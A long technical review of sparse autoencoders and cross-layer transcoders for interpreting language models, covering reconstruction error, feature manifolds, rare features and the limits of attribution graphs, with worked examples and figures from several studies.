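Sparsity penalties discourage dictionaries from recording dense structure. Suppose activations have a component that varies along 20 directions on every token. Latents can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two for each direction, one for each sign, and about 20 of them will be active at any time. With an L0 of 60, that is a third of the active latents, and training may reach a lower loss by leaving the component out. The evidence that real activations contain such a component is indirect, mainly the constant term in the width curves and the very slow improvement on random data. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a separate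 dense channel to dictionaries. That could improve the reconstruction, but someone would still have to work out what the channel represents.

Shrinkage is easier to pin down. Suppose a feature has strength s and the dictionary has learned its direction exactly. If training penalises the activity f of the latent, it minimises

(s − f)² + λf

where λ is the weight of the penalty. For a feature that is strong enough to activate the latent at all, the minimum is at f = s − λ/2, so the latent understates the feature every time. Many newer dictionaries largely avoid this by limiting or penalising the number of active latents instead of their total activity.

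Even so, Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from the Gemma dictionaries were about 10% shorter than the original activations. If this were all shrinkage, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the actual value was about 0.5. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) measured shrinkage by finding the single factor that best rescales the reconstructions to match the activations, and found that reconstructions from the same collection of dictionaries needed almost no rescaling. The two findings are compatible because a reconstruction can be too short even when every latent has the right strength. If it leaves out a perpendicular component with 20% of the activation's squared length, it will be √0.8, or about 0.89, times as long as the original.

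Dead latents, which never activate, reduce a dictionary's effective width without distorting the reconstruction. Some of the error that seems to come from having too few latents may therefore come from training that failed to use the ones available.

### Curved features

Some features, such as the year, the temperature or the day of the week, have many possible values. A model can represent these values along a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold.

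In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires it to track the number of characters in the current line. When they averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the averages do not lie along a single direction. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed the model's line breaks, so the representation affects its behaviour.

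In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten covered this curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlapped so that two or three latents were active at a time. Covering a manifold piece by piece is called tiling. The ten latents reconstructed the average activations closely, apart from slight kinks, so curvature need not leave much reconstruction error if several latents can be active together. However, tiling splits one quantity into ten separate units with many interactions between them, a burden that Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

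Tiling can also use up latents that might have gone to new concepts. Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle, and the dictionary may use only one latent for it on any token. With evenly spaced latents, the unexplained share of the variance is:

| Latents on the circle | FVU |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 0.003 |

Each doubling of the number of latents removes about three-quarters of the remaining error without representing any new feature. If the circle has a radius of 1 and is present on 10% of tokens, going from 8 latents to 16 reduces the average squared error by about 0.0037, or nearly 0.0005 per added latent. A latent for a new feature of the same strength that appears on one token in 10,000 would reduce it by only 0.0001. Training that minimises squared error will therefore tile the circle more finely rather than represent the new feature.

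Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what happens as dictionaries grow. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature covered by n latents is proportional to n^−β. A small β means that extra latents keep helping a little for a long time. If β is larger than α, the number of features that the dictionary finds grows in proportion to N, its number of latents. If β is smaller than α, then

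features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

and the number of features found per latent falls toward zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to cause this. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple on-off features, and a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

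Nobody knows α or β for a real language model, so Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. Their experiments with artificial manifolds give some reason to doubt it. On higher-dimensional hollow spheres, where the feature always has the same strength, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the strength also varied, which they consider more realistic, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension. The dictionary can then describe the whole manifold using a positive and a negative latent for each direction.

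Heavy tiling should also produce many latents with nearly identical directions. The researchers looked for these in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and found few. In one dictionary they examined more closely, every near-duplicate pair included a dead latent, and many of the live ones responded to single digits or letters. They suggest that the dictionary may have started to tile a manifold during training before the extra latents died.

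The character-counting result fits the more optimistic picture. Ten latents for a curve in six dimensions is fewer than the twelve that two per dimension would allow. Gurnee and colleagues also found similar latents in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split by line width.

Latents seem to represent other manifolds less neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of dictionary on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. By their definition, a dictionary captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents, no more numerous than the manifold's dimensions in activation space, reconstructs every point on it. A manifold is shattered if different regions use almost entirely different latents, and diluted if the sets of active latents overlap but no compact group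 accounts for the whole manifold.

To see which of these occurred, Bhalla and colleagues selected latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded each manifold's dimension, which indicates dilution. Most dictionaries represented calendar years with some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Tests on artificial manifolds suggest that L0, the number of latents active per token, is partly responsible. Capture was best when L0 was about four and got worse when it was higher or lower.

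This is evidence against assuming that real manifolds settle at two latents per dimension. It doesn't establish that they show the runaway tiling seen in the simulation, because the researchers used only two dictionary widths and did not measure how many extra latents each manifold took up as the dictionary grew. A more immediate problem is that latents are hard to interpret individually. For example, it is hard to tell from a latent for years ending in 7 that it belongs to a representation of time. Bhalla and colleagues had some success grouping latents by how often they were active together, which recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, which earlier work had tried, did not separate the known manifolds.

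### Dictionaries for a single domain

If unlearned features make up much of the linear error, then a dictionary with fewer features to learn should leave less of that error. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using only medical text, about 195,000 questions and answers totaling 50 million tokens. They compared these with general-purpose dictionaries from the collection that Engels and colleagues had studied. The medical dictionaries explained 15 to 20% more of the variance across the range of L0 values, and splicing them into the model damaged its predictions less.

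Their latents were also more specific. One responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to the use of the enzyme catalase to tell bacteria apart. The examples from a general dictionary, by contrast, included latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

The remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable, as expected under the unlearned-features account. O'Neill and colleagues describe it as a smaller and more purely nonlinear remainder, but only the linear part shrank. The nonlinear FVU they report is higher for the medical dictionaries than for the general ones. Some of the extra nonlinear error may be due to the short training run of 49 million tokens, but the result doesn't support the hope that specialising a dictionary would also remove nonlinear error.

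The experiment shows that some of what a general dictionary leaves unexplained consists of ordinary, describable concepts, such as particular diseases and laboratory tests, that appear too rarely in general text for the dictionary to learn a latent for them. The researchers' conclusion that a domain-specific dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires is too strong, given the nonlinear remainder.

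## Features too rare for a dictionary to learn

A dictionary trained on medical text can learn a latent for mononucleosis because the disease comes up often enough there. In July 2024 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that features too rare for a general dictionary to learn may be the vast majority of what a network represents. His note appeared in *Circuits Updates*, where Anthropic researchers share early ideas.

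### Olah's argument

Olah started from a dictionary with 13 million features, presumably the live latents of the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets cross. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the training text. Claude could also identify Olah, but the dictionary was a long way from having a latent for him. Networks may also have features for memorised text, and these features could be numerous and extremely rare.

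Olah took the term "dark matter" from astronomy and used it in its original, broader sense of matter that nobody could observe directly but whose influence was visible. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that first showed only the brightest stars and now shows fainter ones, and suggested that much of the network might stay out of range. He uses the term for rare features, whereas Engels and colleagues use it for the whole reconstruction error.

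He put a question mark in the note's title and expressed two doubts in the text. The first was that rare features matter less because they seldom come up. The second was that someone might find a version of dictionary learning that is orders of magnitude more efficient, which he considered very uncertain but not impossible. The argument also assumes that the model has a separate feature for each thing it has learned about, which may be false.

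### Why frequency sets a limit

Suppose a feature appears on a fraction p of tokens with strength s, in a direction perpendicular to all the others. A dictionary that lacks a latent for it has an extra average squared error of

p × s²

and adding the latent removes that error. With a limited number of latents, training does best to spend them on the features with the largest values of ps². If all features are equally strong, the most common ones get the latents. A feature that is a hundred times rarer has to be ten times stronger to be worth as much.

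Rare features are also slower to learn, because a latent receives few useful corrections if its feature hardly ever appears. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) calculates this slowdown for features whose frequencies fall off as i^(−α), where i is a feature's rank. Under ordinary training, the slowest of K features takes at least K^α times as long as the fastest to reach the same relative accuracy. With 16,384 features and α = 1, it takes at least 16,384 times as long.

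The training data may contain too few examples of a feature for a dictionary to learn it. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens used to train the largest GPT-4 dictionary, but would more likely than not be absent from the 500 million tokens that Korznikov and colleagues used for each of theirs. The same thing happens with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a dictionary trained on bird photographs that had no proper latent for purple underparts, which very few of the birds have.

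### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues tested whether dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for specific concepts. They gave the model a short prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. By this test, the 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many areas. The test is strict, because a latent for mid-20th-century physicists wouldn't count for Feynman, and a Feynman latent that ranked sixth on the prompt would be missed.

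To measure the effect of frequency, the researchers tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted how often each occurred in text similar to the dictionary's training data. For each dictionary, the chance of finding a latent for a concept rose with frequency along an S-shaped curve, and it passed 50% at roughly the same frequency in all four categories.

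That threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents. In the largest, for example, a concept had an even chance of getting a latent if it appeared slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the three curves nearly coincided. They speculate that this is connected to Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the nth most common item is roughly proportional to 1/n.

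If the pattern continues, learning a concept that appears once in a billion tokens will take a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues add that if each feature must appear a fixed number of times in the training data, the amount of data must also grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so Olah's hundredfold increase in features would take about 10,000 times the compute. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features, and that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model had. *Domain-specific SAEs*, a post about dictionaries for single subjects, reports the researcher Lucius Bushnaq's objection that a model's parameter count limits how many features it can represent,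 so the true number may be too small to require that much compute.

The measurements don't fully establish what causes the threshold. The dictionaries were trained on text much like the model's own training text, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other, and the model may never have formed a clear feature for it. The largest dictionary also had many dead latents, which suggests that a lack of space wasn't the only obstacle.

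### Tests with known features

Artificial activations allow a more direct test of the effect of frequency. Besides the version with equally common features, Korznikov and colleagues ran one in which some of the 3,200 features were far rarer than others. The features were random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each sample added together about 20 of them. The most common appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, with the others spread evenly between on a logarithmic scale. Every dictionary had an L0 of 20 and 3,200 latents, as many as there were features.

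The four types of dictionary each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every sample, recovered 43%.

In this set-up, the most common 9% of features produce nearly 60% of all activity, while the rarest half produce less than 1%. A dictionary could therefore miss that half and its explained variance would hardly change.

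Every type except TopK also failed when the features were equally common, so rarity wasn't the only problem. TopK gives the clearest evidence that frequency matters, because its recovery fell from nearly all of the directions to 43% when the frequencies varied, with the same number of features and the same average activity. It's hard to know how far this applies to language models, because the features in these tests occurred independently of each other, and real ones don't. Korznikov and colleagues also found that TopK had no comparable advantage on Gemma 2 2B, where versions with randomised parts came close to the fully trained one.

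The percentages also depend on what counts as recovery. Korznikov and colleagues counted a direction as recovered if any latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features, instead pairs each latent with at most one true direction and averages the cosines of the pairs. Suppose a dictionary for two perpendicular features has one latent halfway between them and another perpendicular to both. The first rule counts neither feature as recovered. One-to-one matching gives an average cosine of 0.35, and averaging each feature's closest match gives 0.71.

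One-to-one matching can also hide missing features. The benchmark has 16,384 features, but its standard dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, so the score averages over only 4,096 pairs. A dictionary could therefore get a perfect score with three-quarters of the features missing.

Architecture and sparsity make a large difference on this benchmark too. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of dictionary on it and averaged each feature's closest match. TopK scored 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100, while Matryoshka scored 0.31 and 0.38. Shi and colleagues warn against treating such results as a common recovery rate. A dictionary that found 9% of some random vectors is not evidence that a language model has about ten times as many features as its dictionary has latents. But a language model's dictionary can probably also reconstruct activations well while missing most of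 the rare features.

### Looking for rare features on purpose

The simplest remedy is to add more text about the rare subject to the training data. In Anthropic's September 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues looked for latents about biological weapons in the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. They found few, and the most relevant ones concerned materials for dangerous or illegal items in general. After they added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training data, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens.

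Another approach is to train a dictionary for one subject, which reduced the linear part of the error in the medical experiment by O'Neill and colleagues. *Domain-specific SAEs* compares three ways of doing this, using layer 12 activations from Gemma 2B and textbooks in subjects such as physics and biology. The first is to continue training a general dictionary on the textbooks, the second is to train a small dictionary from scratch, and the third is to train a small one on the general dictionary's reconstruction error.

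The first two repaired slightly more of the damage that the general dictionary did to the model's predictions. However, continued training hardly changed the latents, and their top examples still led to the same descriptions. The dictionary trained on the error found latents that were rarer in ordinary web text and less similar to existing ones. Two people who didn't know which dictionary each latent came from also rated these latents as more specific to the subject than those from the small dictionary trained from scratch. The comparison covered one model and a few subjects, but it shows that the best way to reduce the loss may not be the best way to find rare features.

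Both remedies require researchers to know where to look. They can collect text about pathogens because they already suspect the model represents something important about pathogens. They won't oversample the text that activates a rare feature nobody has thought of.

More efficient training avoids this problem. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proposes an update rule that divides out each feature's frequency, so that rarity alone no longer slows the learning of a feature's direction. The method improved the learning of rare features in a version of *SynthSAEBench* with a latent for each of the 16,384 features. But it can't supply examples that the data doesn't contain, and a dictionary with too few latents will still leave some features out. Templeton and colleagues suggest reducing the compute that very wide dictionaries need by running only part of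 the dictionary on each token. To learn features for Olah's coffee shops, some combination of these methods would have to cut the compute required by several orders of magnitude.

### Whether rare concepts need their own latents

A concept without its own latent can still be present in a reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A dictionary of 13 million latents has more than 80 trillion possible pairs. If the model itself represents coffee shops as combinations of common features, the dictionary isn't missing a separate feature for each shop, and Olah's hundredfold estimate is too high.

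Finding a latent for a rare concept in a larger dictionary wouldn't settle this. According to *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a latent that appears only in the larger dictionary may capture something new, or it may be a finer, sparser version of one the smaller dictionary already has. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet seem to contain both kinds. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest became two in the next and eleven in the largest, while a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

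Training can even favour a latent for a mere combination of features. Suppose "coffee shop" and "San Francisco" have perpendicular directions and both are present with strength 1. Two separate latents have a total activity of 2, but a single latent for the pair reconstructs the same activation with an activity of √2, or about 1.4, so its sparsity penalty is smaller. A dictionary with spare latents may therefore learn "San Francisco coffee shop" even if the network has no such feature. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues in which latents from a dictionary of one width decomposed into latents from a dictionary of another width.

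But composition can't explain every fact the model can output. A shop's type and neighbourhood don't determine which corner it is on, so the weights must store that fact somehow. They may do so without a separate direction at the middle layer, for instance by mapping the words in the shop's name directly to the street. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt Olah's count of features, but a weaker reason to doubt that the network contains a lot of rare computation that dictionaries miss.

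To distinguish the two views, researchers could choose coffee shops that have no latent but whose streets the model can name, record activations on many texts about each shop, and average the reconstruction errors for each one. If a shop has its own missing feature, its average error should contain a consistent direction that the errors for neighbouring shops lack. They would then swap this part of the error between two shops, leaving the latents unchanged. If the model now gives the other shop's street, the dictionary has missed something that the model uses to distinguish the shops. If swapping the latents changes the answer and swapping the errors does not, a combination of existing latents is enough to identify the shop. The swap would have to cover every token of the shop's name, since later layers could otherwise recover its identity from the unchanged tokens.

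None of these studies runs that experiment. *Domain-specific SAEs* comes closest, comparing each new latent's direction with the most similar one in the general dictionary. This check can make a combination of existing directions look new, because an equal blend of two perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with either. A better check would compare the new direction with the best combination of two or three existing ones. The combination has to be that small because millions of directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can add up to almost any vector.

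## Tracing one prompt and accounting for the error nodes

Variance figures and lists of missing concepts describe a dictionary's performance only over a large body of text. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025, makes it possible to measure how much the missing part mattered to one particular answer, by including the reconstruction error as nodes in a graph of the computation.

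### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method by tracing how an 18-layer language model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent has a separate output vector for every MLP it contributes to. Training minimises the squared error at all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty on the active latents. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents in total, an L0 of 88 and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, an L0 of 235 and nearly twice the error.

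The researchers then replace the MLPs' outputs with the transcoder's. Errors at early layers change the inputs to later ones, so they can accumulate. On ordinary text, the best replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token 50% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

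A *local* replacement model allows closer study of one prompt. It holds fixed the original model's attention patterns on that prompt, along with the divisors used to rescale the residual stream. At every layer and token, it also adds the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's approximation of it.

With these quantities fixed, a latent's total input is the sum of the direct effects on it, including those that pass through the attention patterns. The latent is active if this sum exceeds a threshold. These effects are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely output tokens.

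Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They then sort related nodes by hand into groups called supernodes. For example, they group three latents that respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt.

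The simplified graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through latents that promote the right letter in the right position, to a "say DAG" group. "National" has very little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it mainly affects the attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph.

Finally, Lindsey and colleagues test the graph by changing latents in the original model. Reversing the sign of the "Digital" or "Analytics" latents weakened the "say DA_" group, as expected from the graph. Some of this agreement is built into the test, because they keep attention fixed and clamp the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. This makes the direct effect of one latent on another almost certain to match the graph. For example, if the graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, suppressing A will weaken B more or less automatically. The real test is whether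 C and the word respond. For this reason, they put the most weight on changes in the model's output.

The researchers often have to set latents to a negative multiple of their original value to change the output. If the chosen latents were the whole mechanism, setting them to zero should be enough. This suggests that something outside them also contributes.

### What the exact match includes

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly, but so would one built from a useless transcoder. Suppose an MLP writes a value of 10 in some direction and the transcoder writes 6. The error node supplies the other 4. If the transcoder had learned nothing and wrote 0, the error node would supply all 10, and the output would still match. The match also holds only for the prompt being traced, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, because the error terms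 are specific to it.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so someone tracing an answer backwards can see that an error node at a certain layer and token contributed to that answer, but not what caused the error.

We can get a rough idea of how much these nodes matter by leaving them out. The 50% agreement above comes from running the replacement model without error correction. Marks and colleagues removed errors from sparse feature circuits, which are graphs of sparse autoencoder latents, and removing errors in the residual stream did the most damage. That result doesn't transfer directly to circuit tracing, which has error nodes only at the MLP outputs. But the errors evidently add up when a transcoder replaces every MLP at once.

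### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. For both, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences are the entries of

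A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that begins at input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from tokens or latents, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. Unlike the replacement score, completeness gives partial credit for a path that begins at an error node but then runs through several latents.

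For example, suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and that latent gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error node. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. With four such steps, completeness would still be 0.80, but the replacement score would be 0.41.

In a representative pair of graphs for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with ordinary transcoders trained for each layer, with 10 million latents in either case:

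| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length can account for most of the difference in replacement scores. The researchers report average path lengths from token to output of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones. If every node got the same share of its input from error nodes, and all paths had the average length, the replacement score would be the completeness score raised to the power of the path length. That gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual 0.61 and 0.37. This is only a rough check, because the path lengths and the scores accompany different example prompts. But it suggests the cross-layer transcoder scores higher mainly because its graphs have fewer steps at which an error node can contribute, while each step is only slightly better explained.

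The scores also use absolute values, so two error nodes that push an output by +5 and −5 count as a large influence even though they cancel. A better replacement model can also get a worse score. In a joint review of circuit research by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, one group fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 so that the model's output changed less when all of them were substituted at once. The KL divergence from the original model's output fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

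### The price of a readable graph

Pruning lowers completeness further, because a removed node counts as error. Ameisen and colleagues give the figures for another acronym prompt at four thresholds, where the threshold is roughly the share of influence to keep:

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

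A person can take in 27 nodes much more easily than 236, but the unexplained share of the input rises from 13% to 42%. Someone could recover some of that share by reading the pruned latents, which are still in the full graph.

The diagrams in the published case studies are simpler still, and have no score for how much of the output they account for. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure this because the diagrams deliberately leave out dull but necessary parts, such as latents that only indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. These omissions are reasonable when explaining an interesting mechanism, but they mean that a convincing diagram is not evidence that it accounts for much of the output.

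### A refusal that could not be traced

Sometimes the computation of interest is mostly in the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware, using scrambled spelling and erratic capital letters, and the model refused. Latents related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated those latents.

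They say this may not be surprising, since the text was unlike most of the transcoder's training data. But the model evidently extracted enough from the scrambled words to refuse, and the dictionary captured almost none of the computation that did this. The same problem occurs with ordinary prompts. After other groups had applied the method to open models such as Gemma 2 2B, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review concluded that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

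Lindsey and colleagues' estimate that they get "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of prompts has to be read with such failures in mind. The estimate is the team's own judgement, which they call difficult to quantify precisely. They didn't derive it from a fixed set of prompts with a stated standard for success. The replacement and completeness scores do come from a fixed set, 260 snippets of ordinary text, but a graph can score well without anyone understanding it. The estimate is therefore useful as a report of what skilled users of the method experienced with one model, but not as a measure of the method's coverage.

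A failure to find a mechanism is also hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it starts a line of verse. They found latents for the planned word in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no latent for the planned word.

### Attention patterns

A graph can also miss the important step even when its error nodes are small. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and gave it three lettered options, with 1945 as B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt. That doesn't explain why the model chose B over A or C, because the choice depends on attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

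In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a way to decompose these patterns. If x_q and x_k are the residual-stream vectors at the current token (the query) and at one it might take information from (the key), then an attention head's score for the pair is, setting aside complications such as positional information,

score = x_q · W x_k

where W is a fixed matrix for that head. A sparse autoencoder writes each vector as a sum of latents, a constant and an error, so the score splits into one term for every pair of components. If 100 latents are active at each position, that gives 10,000 pairs of latents for a single head and a single pair of tokens, and researchers can list the largest.

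This filled in some of the missing explanations. In the "Aunt Sally" example, some of the heads that copied "Sally" had high scores because of latents for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the effect of these latents on those heads' scores, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to the option where "correct answer" latents were active, and moving these latents to another option changed the model's answer. But when the researchers tried to trace how the model had computed the "correct answer" latents, error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

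The extension also has drawbacks. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two latents grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They had also tried methods that replace the attention layers, but the errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs. With autoencoders at every layer, steps through an MLP are no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for the prompt being traced. The error nodes are also now in the residual stream, where Marks and colleagues had found that removing them did the most damage.

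Explaining a score also does not fully explain an attention pattern, which depends on how one token's score compares with all the others. A head may therefore attend to one token because something lowered the scores of the other tokens. The method calculates these negative contributions, but researchers still have to find the important ones by hand.

### Latents that matter by being inactive

Attribution graphs normally show only active latents, but a latent's inactivity is sometimes important too. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default in conversations, and latents for familiar people and answerable questions suppress them. When Haiku answers a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" latents are inactive, but the graph doesn't show them.

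The researchers found the relevant inactive latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and including any latent that was active in either. This works if someone already knows roughly which comparison to make. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive latents to consider, and most are inactive because they have nothing to do with the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for latents that would become active after a single ablation.

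The replacement and completeness scores don't measure this gap, because both cover only the inputs to nodes already in the graph. A graph could have no error nodes and still omit the suppression that determined the answer.

### What happens after a change

The local replacement model matches the original on an unaltered prompt by construction, so a better test is whether the two still agree after a change. In the earlier example, the transcoder wrote 6 and the error node supplied 4. If suppressing a latent reduces the transcoder's output to 3, the local model still adds 4 and gets 7. In the original model, whatever produced the 4 may also change, so the true value could be quite different.

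Ameisen and colleagues changed the residual stream at single tokens in the original model and the local model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of an effect many layers later and much worse at predicting its size. The researchers suspect that the fixed divisors cause much of the error in size, because the original model rescales a vector that has grown and the local model doesn't.

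In another test, on 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in each graph and compared the effects on later latents with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, high enough to help identify which connections matter. The clamping described above may account for some of the agreement, though.

These results support chains of a few layers more strongly than long ones. They also cast some doubt on the idea that the unexplained part is just work not yet done. A wider transcoder reconstructs more of the activations and gets better graph scores, but there is no sign in these tests that it predicts the effects of interventions any better.

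### Whether transcoders skip steps

A 2026 post, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argues that the training objective itself favours graphs with missing steps. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer detect the two ways in which each XOR can be true, and one neuron in the second layer fires only when both XORs are true. The network therefore needs two steps to reach the answer.

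A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but its eight live latents were all in the first layer, where they worked as a lookup table. Four each recognised one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and the other four detected cases where one XOR was false. In the resulting graph, the answer comes straight from the inputs. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered both steps.

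This happens because the sparsity penalty depends on a latent's activity and on the length of all its output vectors joined end to end. Suppose a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined vector has length √4, or 2, whereas the vectors of four separate latents, one for each layer, would have a total length of 4. Once an early latent is active, letting it write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new latents there.

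Real models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the output came from the first two layers when the graphs used a cross-layer transcoder, but it accumulated evenly across layers when they used per-layer transcoders.

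The two tools can also give different accounts of the same behaviour. When Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence, it correctly predicts "sell" at the end of a list of verbs. In the per-layer graph, latents for lists of present-tense verbs combined with latents for words about selling. The verb latents weren't specific to the licence, since they were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists. They were active on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer graph, which made the prediction look like pure memorisation, with no use of general grammar.

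One commenter on the post wanted to see inputs on which the transcoder's shortcut gives the wrong output, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that two different circuits could give the same outputs even on those inputs, just as two people can multiply by different methods and get the same answer. Another commenter thought the licence example might show only that this transcoder had missed a feature. A third had tried something close to the researchers' preferred remedy, which is to penalise each layer's output vectors separately. On Qwen 3, this variant made little difference to how active latents were spread across layers.

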